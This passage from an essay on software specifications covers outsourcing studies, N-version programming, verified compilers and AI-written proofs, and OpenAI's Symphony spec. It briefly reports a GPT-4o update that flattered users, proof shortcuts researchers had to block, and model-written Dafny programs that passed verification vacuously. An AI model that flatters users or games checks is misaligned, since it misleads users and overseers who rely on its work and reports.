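Company D charged 6.4 times as much as Company C, but Company C needed more help. Simula's staff spent 155 hours on Company C's project and between 85 and 108 hours on each of the others. That time included testing, installation and managing the contract as well as clarifying the requirements. As at FINANCE, the invoice left out a good deal of the client's work. At €60 an hour, the 155 hours were worth €9,300, about as much as Company C charged. With the client's time included, Company D cost only 3.4 times as much as Company C.

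All four companies delivered late. The 14 bidders that estimated a delivery time predicted 54 days on average, but even Company D, whose developers worked full time in one room, took 65. Company A, whose estimate came from a consultant with no other part in the project, overran its agreed schedule by 58 per cent. Halfway through, its project manager was tempted to cancel to avoid losing more money, but the company finished to its usual standard to protect its reputation. Simula therefore got a better system than it had paid for. Anda and colleagues thought that on a larger project the company would probably have had to renegotiate.

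Company B had a larger budget and did worse than the researchers expected. It took its design method from a textbook, and they suspected it did so because it thought Simula would approve. The resulting design was too elaborate for a small web application. No one could have predicted this from the specification, which was the same for all four companies.

### How alike the four systems were

The researchers measured reliability by counting the defects found once the systems were in use, giving more weight to serious ones. The weighted totals ranged from 10 to 31, which gives a reproducibility of 2.1, or "low". Only one defect appeared in more than one system.

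In a usability test, 18 people, nearly all of them PhD students, tried three tasks on the systems. Each system's score combined whether they finished, how long they took, how many errors they made and how satisfied they were. The four scores were 113, 86, 84 and 117, with a mean of 100 and a sample standard deviation of about 17.4. Reproducibility is the mean divided by the standard deviation, or about 5.7.

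Anda and colleagues give the inverse of this figure, rounded, as 0.17, which corresponds to 5.9. Either result is "medium" by their own limits, yet they call the reproducibility of usability "high", and Wilson (2011) repeats the label in a review with the same title. The measure is also poorly suited to usability because the score has no natural zero. The researchers point out that they could add a constant to avoid negative scores. Adding 100 to all four scores would leave the gaps between the systems unchanged but double the reproducibility to about 11.5. The results for individual tasks are more informative. With System C, people did very badly on one task and very well on the other two.

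Two experienced programmers separately reviewed the code for maintainability and reached similar conclusions. The first reviewer's scores had a reproducibility of about 2.2, again "low". The researchers combined these opinions with measurements of the code and rated Systems A and D good and Systems B and C poor. *Questioning software maintenance metrics* (Sjoberg, Anda and Mockus, 2012) later compared several such measurements with the effort of maintaining the four systems. System C, the cheapest, turned out to be the easiest to maintain because it had so little code.

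Simula's tests had shown that all four systems did what the specification required, and people were still using them two years later. The companies had delivered four different programs from the set of permitted programs described in the first section, and all were acceptable to the client. So 11 clear pages, with about 100 hours of the client's help, worked well for specifying the functions of a small system. The systems differed most in qualities that the specification hardly covered. Anda and colleagues sensibly recommend specifying those too, but the reversal over System C suggests that even experts may have trouble saying what maintainable code looks like.

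The researchers picked these four companies to differ in price, so the spread among them doesn't show what a client should expect from similar companies. No one built the system from a vaguer or fuller document, so the study can't show how much the 11-page specification helped. On a larger system, the results might have varied more, or the teams might have had more time to correct their mistakes.

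### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

The single shared defect might suggest that separate teams rarely make the same mistake. Engineers have long hoped so, because they could then build very reliable systems from imperfect programs. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. If each of three programs is wrong on one input in a thousand, and their failures are independent, any two fail together on one input in a million. There are three such pairs, so a majority fails on about three inputs in a million.

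John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, doubted that failures were independent, because they thought people solving a hard problem tend to go wrong in the same places. In a test described in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), they asked 27 students at the two universities to each write a program that decides, from radar readings, whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson had rewritten the specification to remove ambiguities that an earlier experiment had exposed. The students could not discuss the work with each other. They sent questions by e-mail, and if a question revealed a general flaw in the specification, everyone received the answer.

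Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests before it entered the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared their answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. A program failed a test if any of its 241 results was wrong. Six programs never failed, and the worst passed more than 99 per cent of the tests.

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that two or more programs would have failed on the same test about 127 times if the failures had been independent. This actually happened 1,255 times, and on two of the tests eight programs failed at once. The faults that programs had in common all involved students from both universities, so shared teaching was not the explanation.

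One of these faults concerned whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is 180 degrees or zero, and more than one student forgot the zero case. Four students compared the cosines of angles, although the specification required comparing the angles themselves. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the students had to use a comparison routine of limited precision, which gave different answers in borderline cases.

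The four companies in the Simula study may have shared more mistakes than anyone noticed. The researchers counted only defects that appeared in ordinary use, and four systems give only six pairs to compare, whereas 27 programs give 351. The kind of program probably mattered too, because developers can build a web application in many different ways, while geometry problems tend to lead many people into the same few mistakes.

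Knight and Leveson attributed the shared faults they examined to a poor grasp of geometry and computer arithmetic, not to the specification. If they were right, the students had broken a clear specification, whereas Simula's systems differed in ways the specification allowed. The students' failure also counts against the strong form of the belief, because developers can make mistakes even when the specification is precise.

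The specification may have been less clear than they thought. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same document to AI agents, whose programs also failed together more often than expected by chance. Ron and his colleagues traced most of the shared failures to a mistake about circles, but some to an ambiguity in how to compare angles. The two readings are mathematically equivalent and differ only under limited precision, so even careful writers could miss the problem.

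### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped to devise N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that Knight and Leveson had tested a casual classroom exercise rather than the method itself. They thought the programs had needed stricter development rules and more testing, and that a six-page specification was too small a problem. They pointed to their own experiment, in which six teams worked from a 64-page specification. Of the 82 faults the teams removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

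In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson wrote that their programs had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates, although they conceded that one comparison might be unfair because the UCLA tests may have been harder. They also objected that counting identical faults is the wrong measure, because two programs can have quite different faults and still fail on the same input. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) set out to explain this pattern in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*. The UCLA papers reported no test of whether failures were independent.

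The two sides also disagreed about how much a specification should contain. The 64-page specification prescribed algorithms, variables and data structures. The UCLA researchers had admitted that one part was "overspecified" and that programmers generally implemented the diagrams from top to bottom. The six designs were meant to differ, but Knight and Leveson concluded that they were practically identical.

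A company buying a single program might see that as a success, because the long document made the builders' work more predictable. But its writers achieved this by doing much of the design themselves. If they had chosen a bad algorithm, all six teams would have implemented it. The experiment suggests that a client can get more uniform results by writing a longer specification, but only by taking on more of the work and more of the risk of being wrong.

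The evidence favours Knight and Leveson on the narrower question of independence. A larger group led by NASA's David Eckhardt collected the same kind of data from 20 programs written at four universities and, by Knight and Leveson's account, reached the same conclusion. The group published the work as *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991). Knight and John Kelly, one of the critics, were both co-authors.

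Voting reduced failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment, and they never claimed it was useless. A single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million on average, and a group of three failed on about 40. The programs' individual failure rates imply that the group would have failed on only about one if the failures had been independent. The gap matters in aircraft, where engineers were already using paired programs. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if their outputs differed for too long.

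Some engineers had also proposed using a second program to test the first. Because working out the right answers to thousands of test cases by hand is expensive, they would run both programs and accept any answer on which the two agreed. A client could check an outsourced program the same way, and a coding agent can write the second version cheaply. A disagreement means either that one program is wrong or that the specification allows both answers. But the programs can also agree on a wrong answer, because both builders may have forgotten the same case. Using different AI models does not remove the problem, as Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*.

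## Formally verified software, where an exact specification does guarantee the program

Comparing two programs covers only the inputs that somebody tries, whereas a proof can cover every input. In formal verification, people write the specification in mathematical logic and prove that the program satisfies it, and a computer checks the proof. The strong form of the belief is most likely to hold here, because the result no longer depends on whether the builder understood the specification.

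With a proof assistant such as Coq (now called Rocq) or Lean, the user writes the program, a theorem about it and a proof in small steps. A small part of the assistant, the kernel, rejects the proof if any step fails. In Dafny, another verification tool, the programmer gives each function a postcondition, which states what must be true when the function finishes, and Dafny searches for most of the proof itself.

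A buyer could in principle accept such a program from a stranger. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* describes proof-carrying code, a scheme in which the supplier delivers the program with a proof and the buyer runs a checker on the proof. The buyer has to trust the checker but not the supplier. FINANCE's managers had no such proof or checker when they inspected their contractors' work.

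### What CompCert's theorem promises

CompCert is a compiler for C, a programming language common in aircraft and other embedded systems. Xavier Leroy led its development at the French research institute INRIA. A compiler error can turn a correct source program into faulty compiled code without warning, so a proof about the source would no longer guarantee the program that runs.

Leroy's theorem concerns a source program S that CompCert has accepted and translated into code C. If S never "goes wrong", for example by reading past the end of an array, then C behaves exactly as S does. A program's behaviour here means whether it eventually stops, together with every input and output along the way. Writing S ⇓ B for "S runs with behaviour B", the theorem is:

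for all S, C and B ∉ Wrong: if Comp(S) = OK(C) and S ⇓ B, then C ⇓ B

The exclusion of programs that go wrong is deliberate. If a program divides by zero and never uses the result, a good compiler may delete the division, and the compiled program will then run where the original would have crashed. A theorem requiring identical behaviour in every case would rule out this optimization.

The theorem would also hold for a compiler that rejected every program, because it applies only when the compiler produces code. Leroy calls such a compiler "verified, although useless". The theorem does not cover speed either. In Leroy's tests, programs compiled with CompCert ran about 7 per cent slower than with the first optimisation level of GCC, a widely used free compiler, and 12 per cent slower than with the second. Leroy had to use ordinary testing to show that the compiler was practical.

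CompCert uses some code that nobody has proved correct. One such routine proposes which variables should share the processor's few registers, and a small verified program checks the proposed assignment. If the check fails, compilation stops. Checking an assignment is much easier than finding a good one, just as checking a proof is much easier than finding one.

### Testing compilers with random programs

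Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested CompCert alongside ordinary compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. Their tool, Csmith, generated random C programs. They compiled each one with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. A compiler that disagreed with the majority was probably at fault.

This works only if each test program has a single correct output. The 1999 C standard leaves 191 kinds of behaviour undefined and lets compilers choose freely in 52 other situations, so two correct compilers could produce different outputs from the same program. Most of Csmith's complexity came from avoiding programs that depend on such behaviour. The method is a form of the voting that Knight and Leveson had studied, but the Utah researchers never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output. They suggested that this was because compilers represent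 programs internally in very different ways and so make different mistakes.

Over three years, they reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, another free compiler. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

CompCert also had bugs, but in unusual places. Six wrong-code bugs were in the unverified front end, the part that first reads the source program. One made CompCert evaluate a comparison with −1 as false when it was true. Two more bugs came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted the 16-bit limit on one field of an instruction. CompCert could therefore generate a number too large for the field, though the assembler, the next tool in the chain, caught the error.

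Yang and colleagues spent about six years of processor time looking for wrong-code bugs in the verified middle of CompCert and found none, though they had found bugs in that part of every other compiler they tested. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler they had tested in which Csmith could not find any wrong-code errors. Csmith's programs contained no floating-point numbers, strings or recursion, so the result is little evidence about how CompCert handles those. But the bugs they did find in CompCert were all outside the theorem or in its description of the processor, which is strong evidence that the proof worked.

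Leroy had listed what users of CompCert still had to trust: the formal descriptions of C and the processor, the unverified parts, the tools that built the compiler, and Coq itself. He thought the descriptions were perhaps the most delicate of these, because no proof can show that they match the C standard and common practice. The developers have since verified more of the compiler, including its parser in 2014. In March 2026, the CompCert project announced that the compiler had qualified for use on a flight computer for ATR 42 and 72 aircraft.

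Compilers suit the strong form unusually well. Nearly everyone who uses a compiler wants its output to mean the same as its input, and the C standard had described what C programs mean long before CompCert existed. Turning that description into logic was hard, but Leroy's team did not have to find out how a particular bank counts its transfers.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

In a distributed system, several servers keep copies of the same data, which must stay consistent even when messages arrive late or machines fail. The protocols for this are notoriously difficult to implement. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems with machine-checked proofs (IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar) and found 16 bugs.

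| Origin | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require servers to carry out each request only once |
| Assumptions about the surroundings | 11 | Verdi's code assumed that one read from the network would return a client's whole request |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool could accept any program if the prover crashed |

The 11 bugs in the middle row arose in or around the shim, the thin layer of code that connects a verified program to the network, disk and operating system. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose or duplicate messages. Verdi erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash at the wrong moment lost data. One function, generated from verified code, could run out of memory when a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind,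 because the proof did not cover memory limits. Swartout and Balzer had used nearly the same example, a stack that is unbounded in theory but limited in practice.

The IronFleet specification bug is more relevant to buyers. Suppose a customer sends an instruction to deposit €100 and the network delivers it twice. The server has to recognise the duplicate, and IronFleet's did. Fonseca's group disabled that feature by changing seven lines of code, and the altered program still passed verification. When the group reported this, the developers replied that they had known about the omission. They said it was outside the property they had set out to prove and that the application could deal with duplicates, and they added a comment to the code to make this clear. Both sides understood what the specification required but disagreed about whether it should have required more, which no proof could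 settle.

The tool bugs show that the checking process can also fail. IronFleet came with incompatible libraries that crashed its prover, and the build tool reported the crash as a success. The tool would therefore have passed a program that asserted a plain falsehood. The faults were in the software around the prover, not in its core reasoning.

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the study and found no mistakes in how the three systems implemented their protocols. A year of bug reports for four unverified systems included 12 such mistakes. The researchers warn against comparing bug counts directly, because the unverified systems were much larger and had many more users. Finding no protocol bugs is still impressive, because the proofs were meant to exclude them.

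### The price of a proof

Proof used to cost far more than most buyers would pay. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C, spent roughly 2.2 person-years designing and writing it and about 20 on the proof. About nine of those 20 went into reusable tools and libraries. The CompCert compiler took about 3 person-years at first, and the total had reached 4 by the time Leroy (2011) gave the talk *Verifying a compiler*. Of its original 42,000 lines of Coq, 76 per cent were proof and only 10 per cent specified the languages involved.

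The seL4 specification was also unfinished when the proof began, even though experts had written it in logic. In the first stage of the proof, the team made about 300 changes to their most abstract specification and 200 to a more detailed one. About half of the changes dealt with bugs in the algorithms or design, and the rest made the proof easier.

AI has since made proofs much easier to produce. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), models had to write a program and its proof from a formal specification. They succeeded on 82.2 per cent of tasks in Dafny but only 26.8 per cent in Lean. By February 2026, Anthropic's agents had written a 100,000-line C compiler in two weeks for under $20,000. Leonardo de Moura, the chief architect of Lean, pointed out in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) that nobody had verified the compiler, and he thought that AI could not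 yet do so.

Later results suggest that finding proofs is becoming less of an obstacle. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) gave a general coding agent running Claude Opus 4.7 the lemmas of Iris, a Coq library for reasoning about programs whose parts run at the same time. Proving a single Iris lemma can take an expert days. The agent wrote a complete proof and, if Coq returned an error, read the message and tried again, up to 30 times. It proved all 4,257 lemmas in the library's four core modules without expert help.

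The kernel checked every proof, so the proofs' correctness did not depend on how the agent had found them. The researchers also blocked shortcuts, such as marking a lemma as accepted without proof or dropping it. People had already proved these lemmas in Coq, so the model may have seen some of the proofs in training. However, the model also proved 72 lemmas that nobody had ported to the Lean version of Iris, which makes memory a less likely explanation for the whole result.

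Other projects give a rough idea of the time saved. In Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* project, models translated 97 per cent of 1,276 statements from a Coq textbook and proved the translations correct. People spent about two days on six very hard statements, and the models then finished the rest. The company estimated that verifying everything by hand would have taken 2.5 person-years. According to slides from Lean (2026), Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore used Claude to verify a safety checker for Move, a language for financial contracts, in 27 working days instead of an estimated five to six months. Both estimates come from people reporting their own successes, but even if they are several times too high, the time saved is large.

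Whole systems are harder to verify. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* reports an AI system that proved up to 77.6 per cent of the theorems in a benchmark drawn from seL4. In *Vero* (2026), agents that had to write both code and proofs for software with many modules did not fully succeed.

### What cheaper proofs leave to people

In all these projects, the agents already had a statement to prove. People had written the Iris lemmas and the specifications in *Vero*. Theorem Labs generated its specifications automatically, but it was translating existing text, so "correct" meant matching the original. CompCert had the same advantage. A company that wants a new billing system either has no earlier version to match or has one full of rules that nobody remembers.

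A verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library, shows how much a guarantee depends on the statement proved. Ten AI agents built it in Lean (kirancodes, *who watches the watchers*). AI Engineer (2026) reports that the work took about a week and that the proof is 32,000 lines long. The theorem is short. If the data is smaller than one gibibyte, compressing and then decompressing it returns the original data at every compression level (de Moura, 2026, *Lean*).

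Someone who asked in plain English for a program that gets the data back might not have thought of the size limit. The theorem also omits a more basic requirement, that the program save space. A program that returned its input unchanged when compressing and decompressing would satisfy the same equation, much as the function that returns an empty list satisfies a careless specification of sorting. The AI-written library also passed a test suite, which is better evidence that it compresses files.

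A short theorem is still much easier to review than a long program. The top-level specification of seL4 is about a third the size of its C code and uses simpler concepts. But its developers conceded that the proof could not guarantee that the specification described what users expected. When proofs took years, the people working on them had time to notice such problems. An agent that finishes in a week gives people less time to notice them, although the buyer loses little by discarding the result and starting again.

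Researchers have therefore tried to have models write the formal specification too. *AutoReSpec* (Ayon and Ahmed, 2026) used models to write specifications for existing Java programs, and a verifier accepted at least one specification for 67 of the 72 programs. To test how much the specifications required, the researchers deliberately introduced small errors into the programs. On average, the specifications ruled out 69.2 per cent of these errors. Such specifications can help people maintain old code, but they describe what the program already does, so if it calculates a discount wrongly, the specification may require the wrong discount.

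Starting from a description of the need avoids that problem but introduces others. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced an earlier method in which a model writes Dafny programs, and ran it on 164 small programming problems. Dafny accepted 99.1 per cent of the programs. Yet 94.7 per cent of those had no postcondition, so Dafny had checked things such as whether the program would finish but not whether its answer was right. Only 1.9 per cent had a postcondition that referred to the separate specification. A few of the others may have had a useful requirement written directly into the code, which the researchers' check would have missed.

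They then tested their own system, in which AI agents write the specification, the program and the proof, and every accepted program must refer to the specification. On two sets of problems, 11.5 and 14.8 per cent of the verified programs still failed tests that the agents had not seen. The researchers give the example of a function that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the answer not be negative, a program that always returns 0 passes verification, although the correct answer for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7. Some of the failures may have had other causes, such as faults in translating the programs from Dafny to Rust for testing. Success was also rare on the harder set, where only 535 of 6,870 attempts produced a verified program that passed the tests.

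Software can find some bad specifications. *Vero* let agents try to prove that a specification was impossible to satisfy, which exposed mistakes that the people preparing the benchmark had missed. An agent can detect a contradictory specification by logic alone, because such a specification is wrong whatever the client wants. To detect one that is consistent but too weak, Vempaty and colleagues recommend testing whether it accepts any answers already known to be wrong. Anyone can supply a wrong answer for the largest number in a list, but supplying one for FINANCE's current accounts would have required someone who knew the forgotten rules.

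## Symphony: rebuilding a program from OpenAI's published specification

People usually write specifications for coding agents in English rather than in logic, in Markdown files (plain text with simple marks for headings and lists). No checker can prove that a program satisfies such a specification. Some people in the AI industry nevertheless expect these files to replace code as the main thing programmers write and keep.

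Sean Grove, who worked on alignment research at OpenAI, made this case in a 2025 conference talk, *The New Code*. He estimated that code accounts for only 10 to 20 per cent of the value of a programmer's work, and that the rest is communication, such as finding out what users need and agreeing on a plan. Grove thought it odd that people who build software by prompting a model keep the code and throw away the prompt, which he compared to shredding source code and storing the compiled program. He called code "a lossy projection from the specification" because it leaves out the purposes behind the program. He said a robust enough specification would let models produce good programs in several languages.

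This is the opposite of Reeves's view that source code is the only true representation of a design. Grove is right that code omits reasons. FINANCE's old current-account programs showed what the system did but not why. But code also contains many decisions that nobody wrote into the specification, and a model working from English has to make them itself.

Grove's main example was OpenAI's Model Spec, a set of Markdown files describing how the company wants its models to behave. Prose can't capture every nuance, so each clause has an identifier that leads to a file of difficult prompts for testing it. The Model Spec already had a section against sycophancy when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users absurdly. The section had not prevented the flattery, but Grove said that it let everyone recognise the behaviour as a bug, and OpenAI withdrew the update.

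### What OpenAI published

In early 2026 OpenAI released a program, Symphony, in a form that lets anyone test Grove's idea. The company's engineers had found they could supervise only three to five sessions of Codex, its coding agent, before losing track. Symphony watches a task board in Linear, a project-management program, and starts an agent in a separate folder for each open task that is not waiting for another. It restarts agents that crash or stall, and people review the results. In *An open-source spec for Codex orchestration*, Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock (2026) report that some OpenAI teams merged six times as many code changes within three weeks of adopting Symphony.

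OpenAI published a working version in Elixir, a programming language suited to running many processes at once. But the first option in OpenAI's instructions is to "make your own", by telling a coding agent to implement Symphony from a file called SPEC.md in any language. A later version of that file, the *Symphony Service Specification*, runs to 2,169 lines and mixes several kinds of text:

| Kind of text | Example |
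|---|---|
| Requirement | An agent may run only in the folder for its own task |
| Choice left to the builder | Whether a person must approve an agent's commands |
| Data structure | 14 named fields describing a running session |
| Formula | How long to wait before retrying a failed task |
| Pseudocode | Step-by-step procedures for starting up, polling the board and retrying |
| Description of a test | Labels from the task board end up in lower case |

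The formula for retries is delay = min(10,000 × 2^(attempt − 1), maximum), in milliseconds. The program waits 10 seconds after the first failure, then 20, then 40, up to a limit, normally five minutes. A programmer could copy this almost directly into code.

The file also gives its retry rules in both prose and pseudocode, and the two don't match. In the prose, the program retries a task only if it is "still candidate-eligible", a term the file does not define. If the term refers to the rules for starting a new task, no retry could begin, because those rules exclude tasks the program has already claimed, and a task awaiting a retry is still claimed. The pseudocode checks only that the task is still active and that there is room for another agent. A program that followed the pseudocode could therefore restart a task that had since become blocked by another. Builders would have to guess what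 OpenAI meant, though most would probably guess correctly.

Readers disagreed about the file's quality. In *OpenAI Symphony*, Septryana (2026) called it a near-perfect example of how to write for agents and praised its separate layers and clear places for users to add their own scripts. The post does not describe an attempt to build anything from the file.

### Gonzalez's attempt in Haskell

In *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026), Gabriella Gonzalez describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to build Symphony in the programming language Haskell, following OpenAI's instructions. The program had several bugs, which Claude fixed when prompted. It then ran without error messages, but the Codex agent it started made no progress on the very simple task of creating an empty repository (a folder that keeps a history of its files).

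Gonzalez does not identify the cause, which could be the specification, Claude's reading of it or the way the program was set up. Gonzalez also made only one attempt, in March 2026, and coding agents have improved a good deal since. When some people said a more common language would have worked better, Gonzalez replied that an agent that struggles with Haskell can't reliably generalise beyond its training data. That may be a fair criticism of the agent, but it does not show that the specification was at fault.

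Gonzalez uses Symphony to argue against two beliefs. The first is that a specification is simpler than the corresponding code. According to Gonzalez, people who see coding agents as the next generation of outsourcing hope that engineers will become managers who write specifications and delegate the rest. This works only if specifying the work takes less effort than doing it. Gonzalez thought SPEC.md showed that it does not, because so much of the file already reads like code. One section deliberately repeats earlier material to help agents. Like Dijkstra, whom the essay quotes at length, Gonzalez holds that changing the notation doesn't remove the need for precision.

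Gonzalez wrote that the specification was one-sixth the size of the Elixir program and doubted that making it longer would help. Gonzalez cited a story by Jorge Luis Borges in which an empire's mapmakers make a map as large as the empire, and later generations find it useless.

The other belief is that writing a specification makes people think harder than writing code. Gonzalez agrees that it should, but argues that companies now adopt specifications to deliver software faster, which leaves no time for thinking. Gonzalez thought parts of SPEC.md read like careless AI-written text, a collection of "specification-shaped" sentences written without an understanding of the whole. If Berry and Wing were right that specifying first works because people think the problem through twice, a company that has a model write the specification in a hurry loses much of the benefit.

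The size comparison is weak evidence for either side. In a Lobsters thread about the essay, one programmer counted 3,388 lines of Markdown and 16,063 lines of Elixir in Symphony's repository, and took the gap as a sign that the specification was simpler. Another programmer used AI to help write a detailed specification, had an agent build a prototype from it, and tidied the code until it was shorter than the specification. Building the prototype exposed many ambiguities, but the programmer still thought the specification had saved time, because problems came to light through it before anyone built the wrong thing.

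### OpenAI's own versions

OpenAI had much better results. Kotliarskyi and colleagues write that Codex built the Elixir version from the specification "in one shot". They then had it build Symphony in TypeScript, Go, Rust, Java and Python, and report that it succeeded every time.

They don't explain how they judged success. They also had an advantage over Gonzalez, because they already knew how Symphony should behave and could correct the specification whenever a version went wrong. They used the extra versions to find ambiguities and simplify the design, so at least some of those versions must have revealed problems.

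Alex Kotliarskyi, who created Symphony, gives a slightly different history in *Building Symphony*, a post on his own site. He recalls starting from the Elixir program and extracting its useful ideas into text, then having Codex rebuild it in several languages and fixing the gaps he found. The joint account puts the specification before the Elixir program. In both accounts, the team had a working version of some kind before it wrote the specification. The earliest version was a single Codex session that checked the task board and started other agents.

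Some of the specification's content came from that experience. Kotliarskyi lists features that weren't obvious at the start, such as limiting how many turns an agent may take before it starts afresh. Without the limit, an agent could keep repeating itself because of what was already in its conversation. Swartout and Balzer would have recognised this as a lack of foresight. OpenAI's success therefore shows that an agent can rebuild a program from a document that people have corrected against working versions, but a client who wants something new has no working version to use for this.

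Rebuilding a program several times is a cheap way to find ambiguities in its specification, since a coding agent can produce four versions for far less than Simula paid its four companies. But the versions may share mistakes, as Knight and Leveson's did, especially if the same model writes them all.

Kotliarskyi also had a more modest aim than Grove. He places the specification on a "spectrum of specificity" between a bare idea and a finished program, and hopes people will add features that only they care about. A specification with that aim should permit many different programs.

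### Sufficient without being complete

In *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code*, Hillel Wayne, who writes about formal methods, responded to the slogan that a detailed specification is code. He argued that a specification is different from a program as long as more than one program satisfies it. He calls a specification sufficient if the client would be happy with any program that satisfies it, leaving aside absurd ones such as a unit converter that secretly mines cryptocurrency. The strong form of the belief requires a specification to be sufficient in this sense, and Wayne is right that such a specification can leave many details open.

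It is harder to tell when a specification is sufficient. In Wayne's example, a businessperson asks for a text box on a website that converts miles to kilometres. The request leaves open which web framework to use and whether to multiply by 1.6, 1.61 or 1.609. Wayne writes that if the person is happy with whatever Claude makes, the specification was sufficient. But by his own definition, one good program doesn't prove that, because the next one built from it might be unacceptable. For a 100-mile route, multiplying by 1.6 gives 160 kilometres and multiplying by 1.609 gives 160.9. Someone planning a drive would accept either result, but a race organiser would reject 160.

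Wayne still expects clients to need programmers, because non-programmers have seldom managed to write in formal languages. He disagrees with the slogan mainly over definitions, whereas Gonzalez is mostly concerned with cost and reliability. An example from the Lobsters thread supports both. The JavaScript specification is so detailed that two projects try to derive a working interpreter from it automatically, with some success. Yet it does not cover how to reclaim memory that a program no longer needs, which every browser has to do well. The specification is simpler than a browser's JavaScript engine, but nobody could derive one from the specification alone.

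Other replies rest on what models already know. In Conffab's *Reports of code’s death are greatly exaggerated* (2026), a veteran software engineer who had watched tools that promised to replace programmers disappoint people since the 1980s agreed with the slogan until late 2025. By March 2026 the engineer had changed their mind, because fairly imprecise descriptions now produced systems very close to the intended ones. This is a personal impression, but it fits how people use these tools. Someone who asks for a to-do list, for example, doesn't want to specify what happens when they tick a box.

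Relying on convention can fail when a client differs from the norm and doesn't think to mention it. *No, LLM is not going to replace software engineers, here's why* (2026) uses the example of the request "build me a login page". A model trained on many login pages will produce a typical one, but it has no information about this client's system. If a bank's rules require it to lock an account after three wrong passwords, a typical page may not comply. Convention saves a lot of writing, provided someone can list how the client differs from the norm.

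### What has to survive a rewrite

The programmer Chad Fowler discusses both essays in *When Does a Specification Become a Program?* (2026). He accepts Wayne's definition but finds it more useful to ask which information has to survive if a team throws away its program and generates a new one.

Suppose someone added an instruction to a database query to use a particular index after the query became very slow. An agent rewriting the program might reasonably delete the instruction, and the query would slow down again. Fowler would instead record the requirement, for example that 95 per cent of these queries must finish within 100 milliseconds. A new program could then meet that requirement another way.

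By this test, a specification may contain code, and some English doesn't belong in it. Every rewrite may have to keep a 300-line description of a communication protocol, but it can drop a page of prose about how the current program stores temporary data. In Symphony, a rewrite would have to keep the rule that confines each agent to its own folder. It might not have to keep the 14 fields describing a session, since another program could keep its records differently. So Gonzalez was right that SPEC.md contains a lot of implementation detail, but that detail is unnecessary because a rewrite could change it, not because it resembles code.

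Chad Fowler concedes that if people have to record every implementation decision a second time, they have two programs to maintain. He hopes that agents will do most of the clerical work of keeping the records consistent, leaving people to decide what matters. That may be difficult, because an agent can settle thousands of open details in seconds and nobody will inspect most of them. As of August 2026, he had not seen any substantial system in use whose parts a team could discard and reliably regenerate without losing something important.

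### A specification shared by nine software kits

Evgeny Khokhlov of Ably describes an attempt to work this way in *Part 2: Spec Is Not Enough*. He had spent three years maintaining one specification for nine software development kits, the packages that let programmers use a company's service from their own code. For about a year, Ably had also been giving the specification to language models.

Khokhlov found that going straight from specification to code worked very well when the specification fully determined the behaviour, there was plenty of test data, and speed didn't matter much. His examples include database queries, rules for retrying failed requests, and state machines, which model-driven tools had also handled well. For features with several interacting parts, he recommends first settling the design in a short document that names the main parts and shows how data moves between them.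 Otherwise the model may produce code that passes every test but still needs a lot of work.

He calls this the difference between correct and good software, and considers speed and maintainability outside a specification's scope. That is too strict, because a client can specify a time limit, as Chad Fowler does for the database query, and the Simula researchers recommended specifying such qualities. Maintainability is harder to specify in a way that anyone could check.

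Khokhlov gives no measurements. His specification had also been used for years across nine kits, so programmers had presumably found and removed many of its ambiguities before anyone gave it to a model. A new specification would probably give worse results.

### What tests add to prose

Drew Breunig's whenwords meets all of Khokhlov's conditions. Breunig released this software library, which contains no code, in January 2026 and described it in *All You Need is Specs?* (2026). It turns timestamps into phrases such as "five hours ago". Users get a specification, a file of tests and a short prompt to paste into a coding agent. The prompt contains instructions to write five functions and keep running the tests until they all pass. Breunig found that Claude Code built the library on the first attempt in every language he tried.

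The library has about 750 tests, according to Breunig's talk *the spec driven development triangle* (2026), and each gives an input and the expected output. Every version of the library must pass the same set of these conformance tests, whatever language it is written in. Because each test has a definite result, an agent that misinterprets a sentence about rounding may see a test fail, and it can then correct the code without anyone explaining the sentence again. FINANCE's managers had to get that kind of feedback by asking programmers to repeat explanations back to them. Willison (2026), in *A Software Library with No Code*, found it astonishing how far good tests of this kind could take an agent.

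But tests can be wrong too. A month after the release, Breunig reported in *The Rise of Spec Driven Development* that a contributor, Mathias Lafeldt, had found three tests that contradicted the prose. The prose called for rounding up in several situations, but these tests required rounding down, so no program could satisfy both. Because the prompt required every test to pass, any version that met this requirement must have violated the prose, and its user would have seen no failures.

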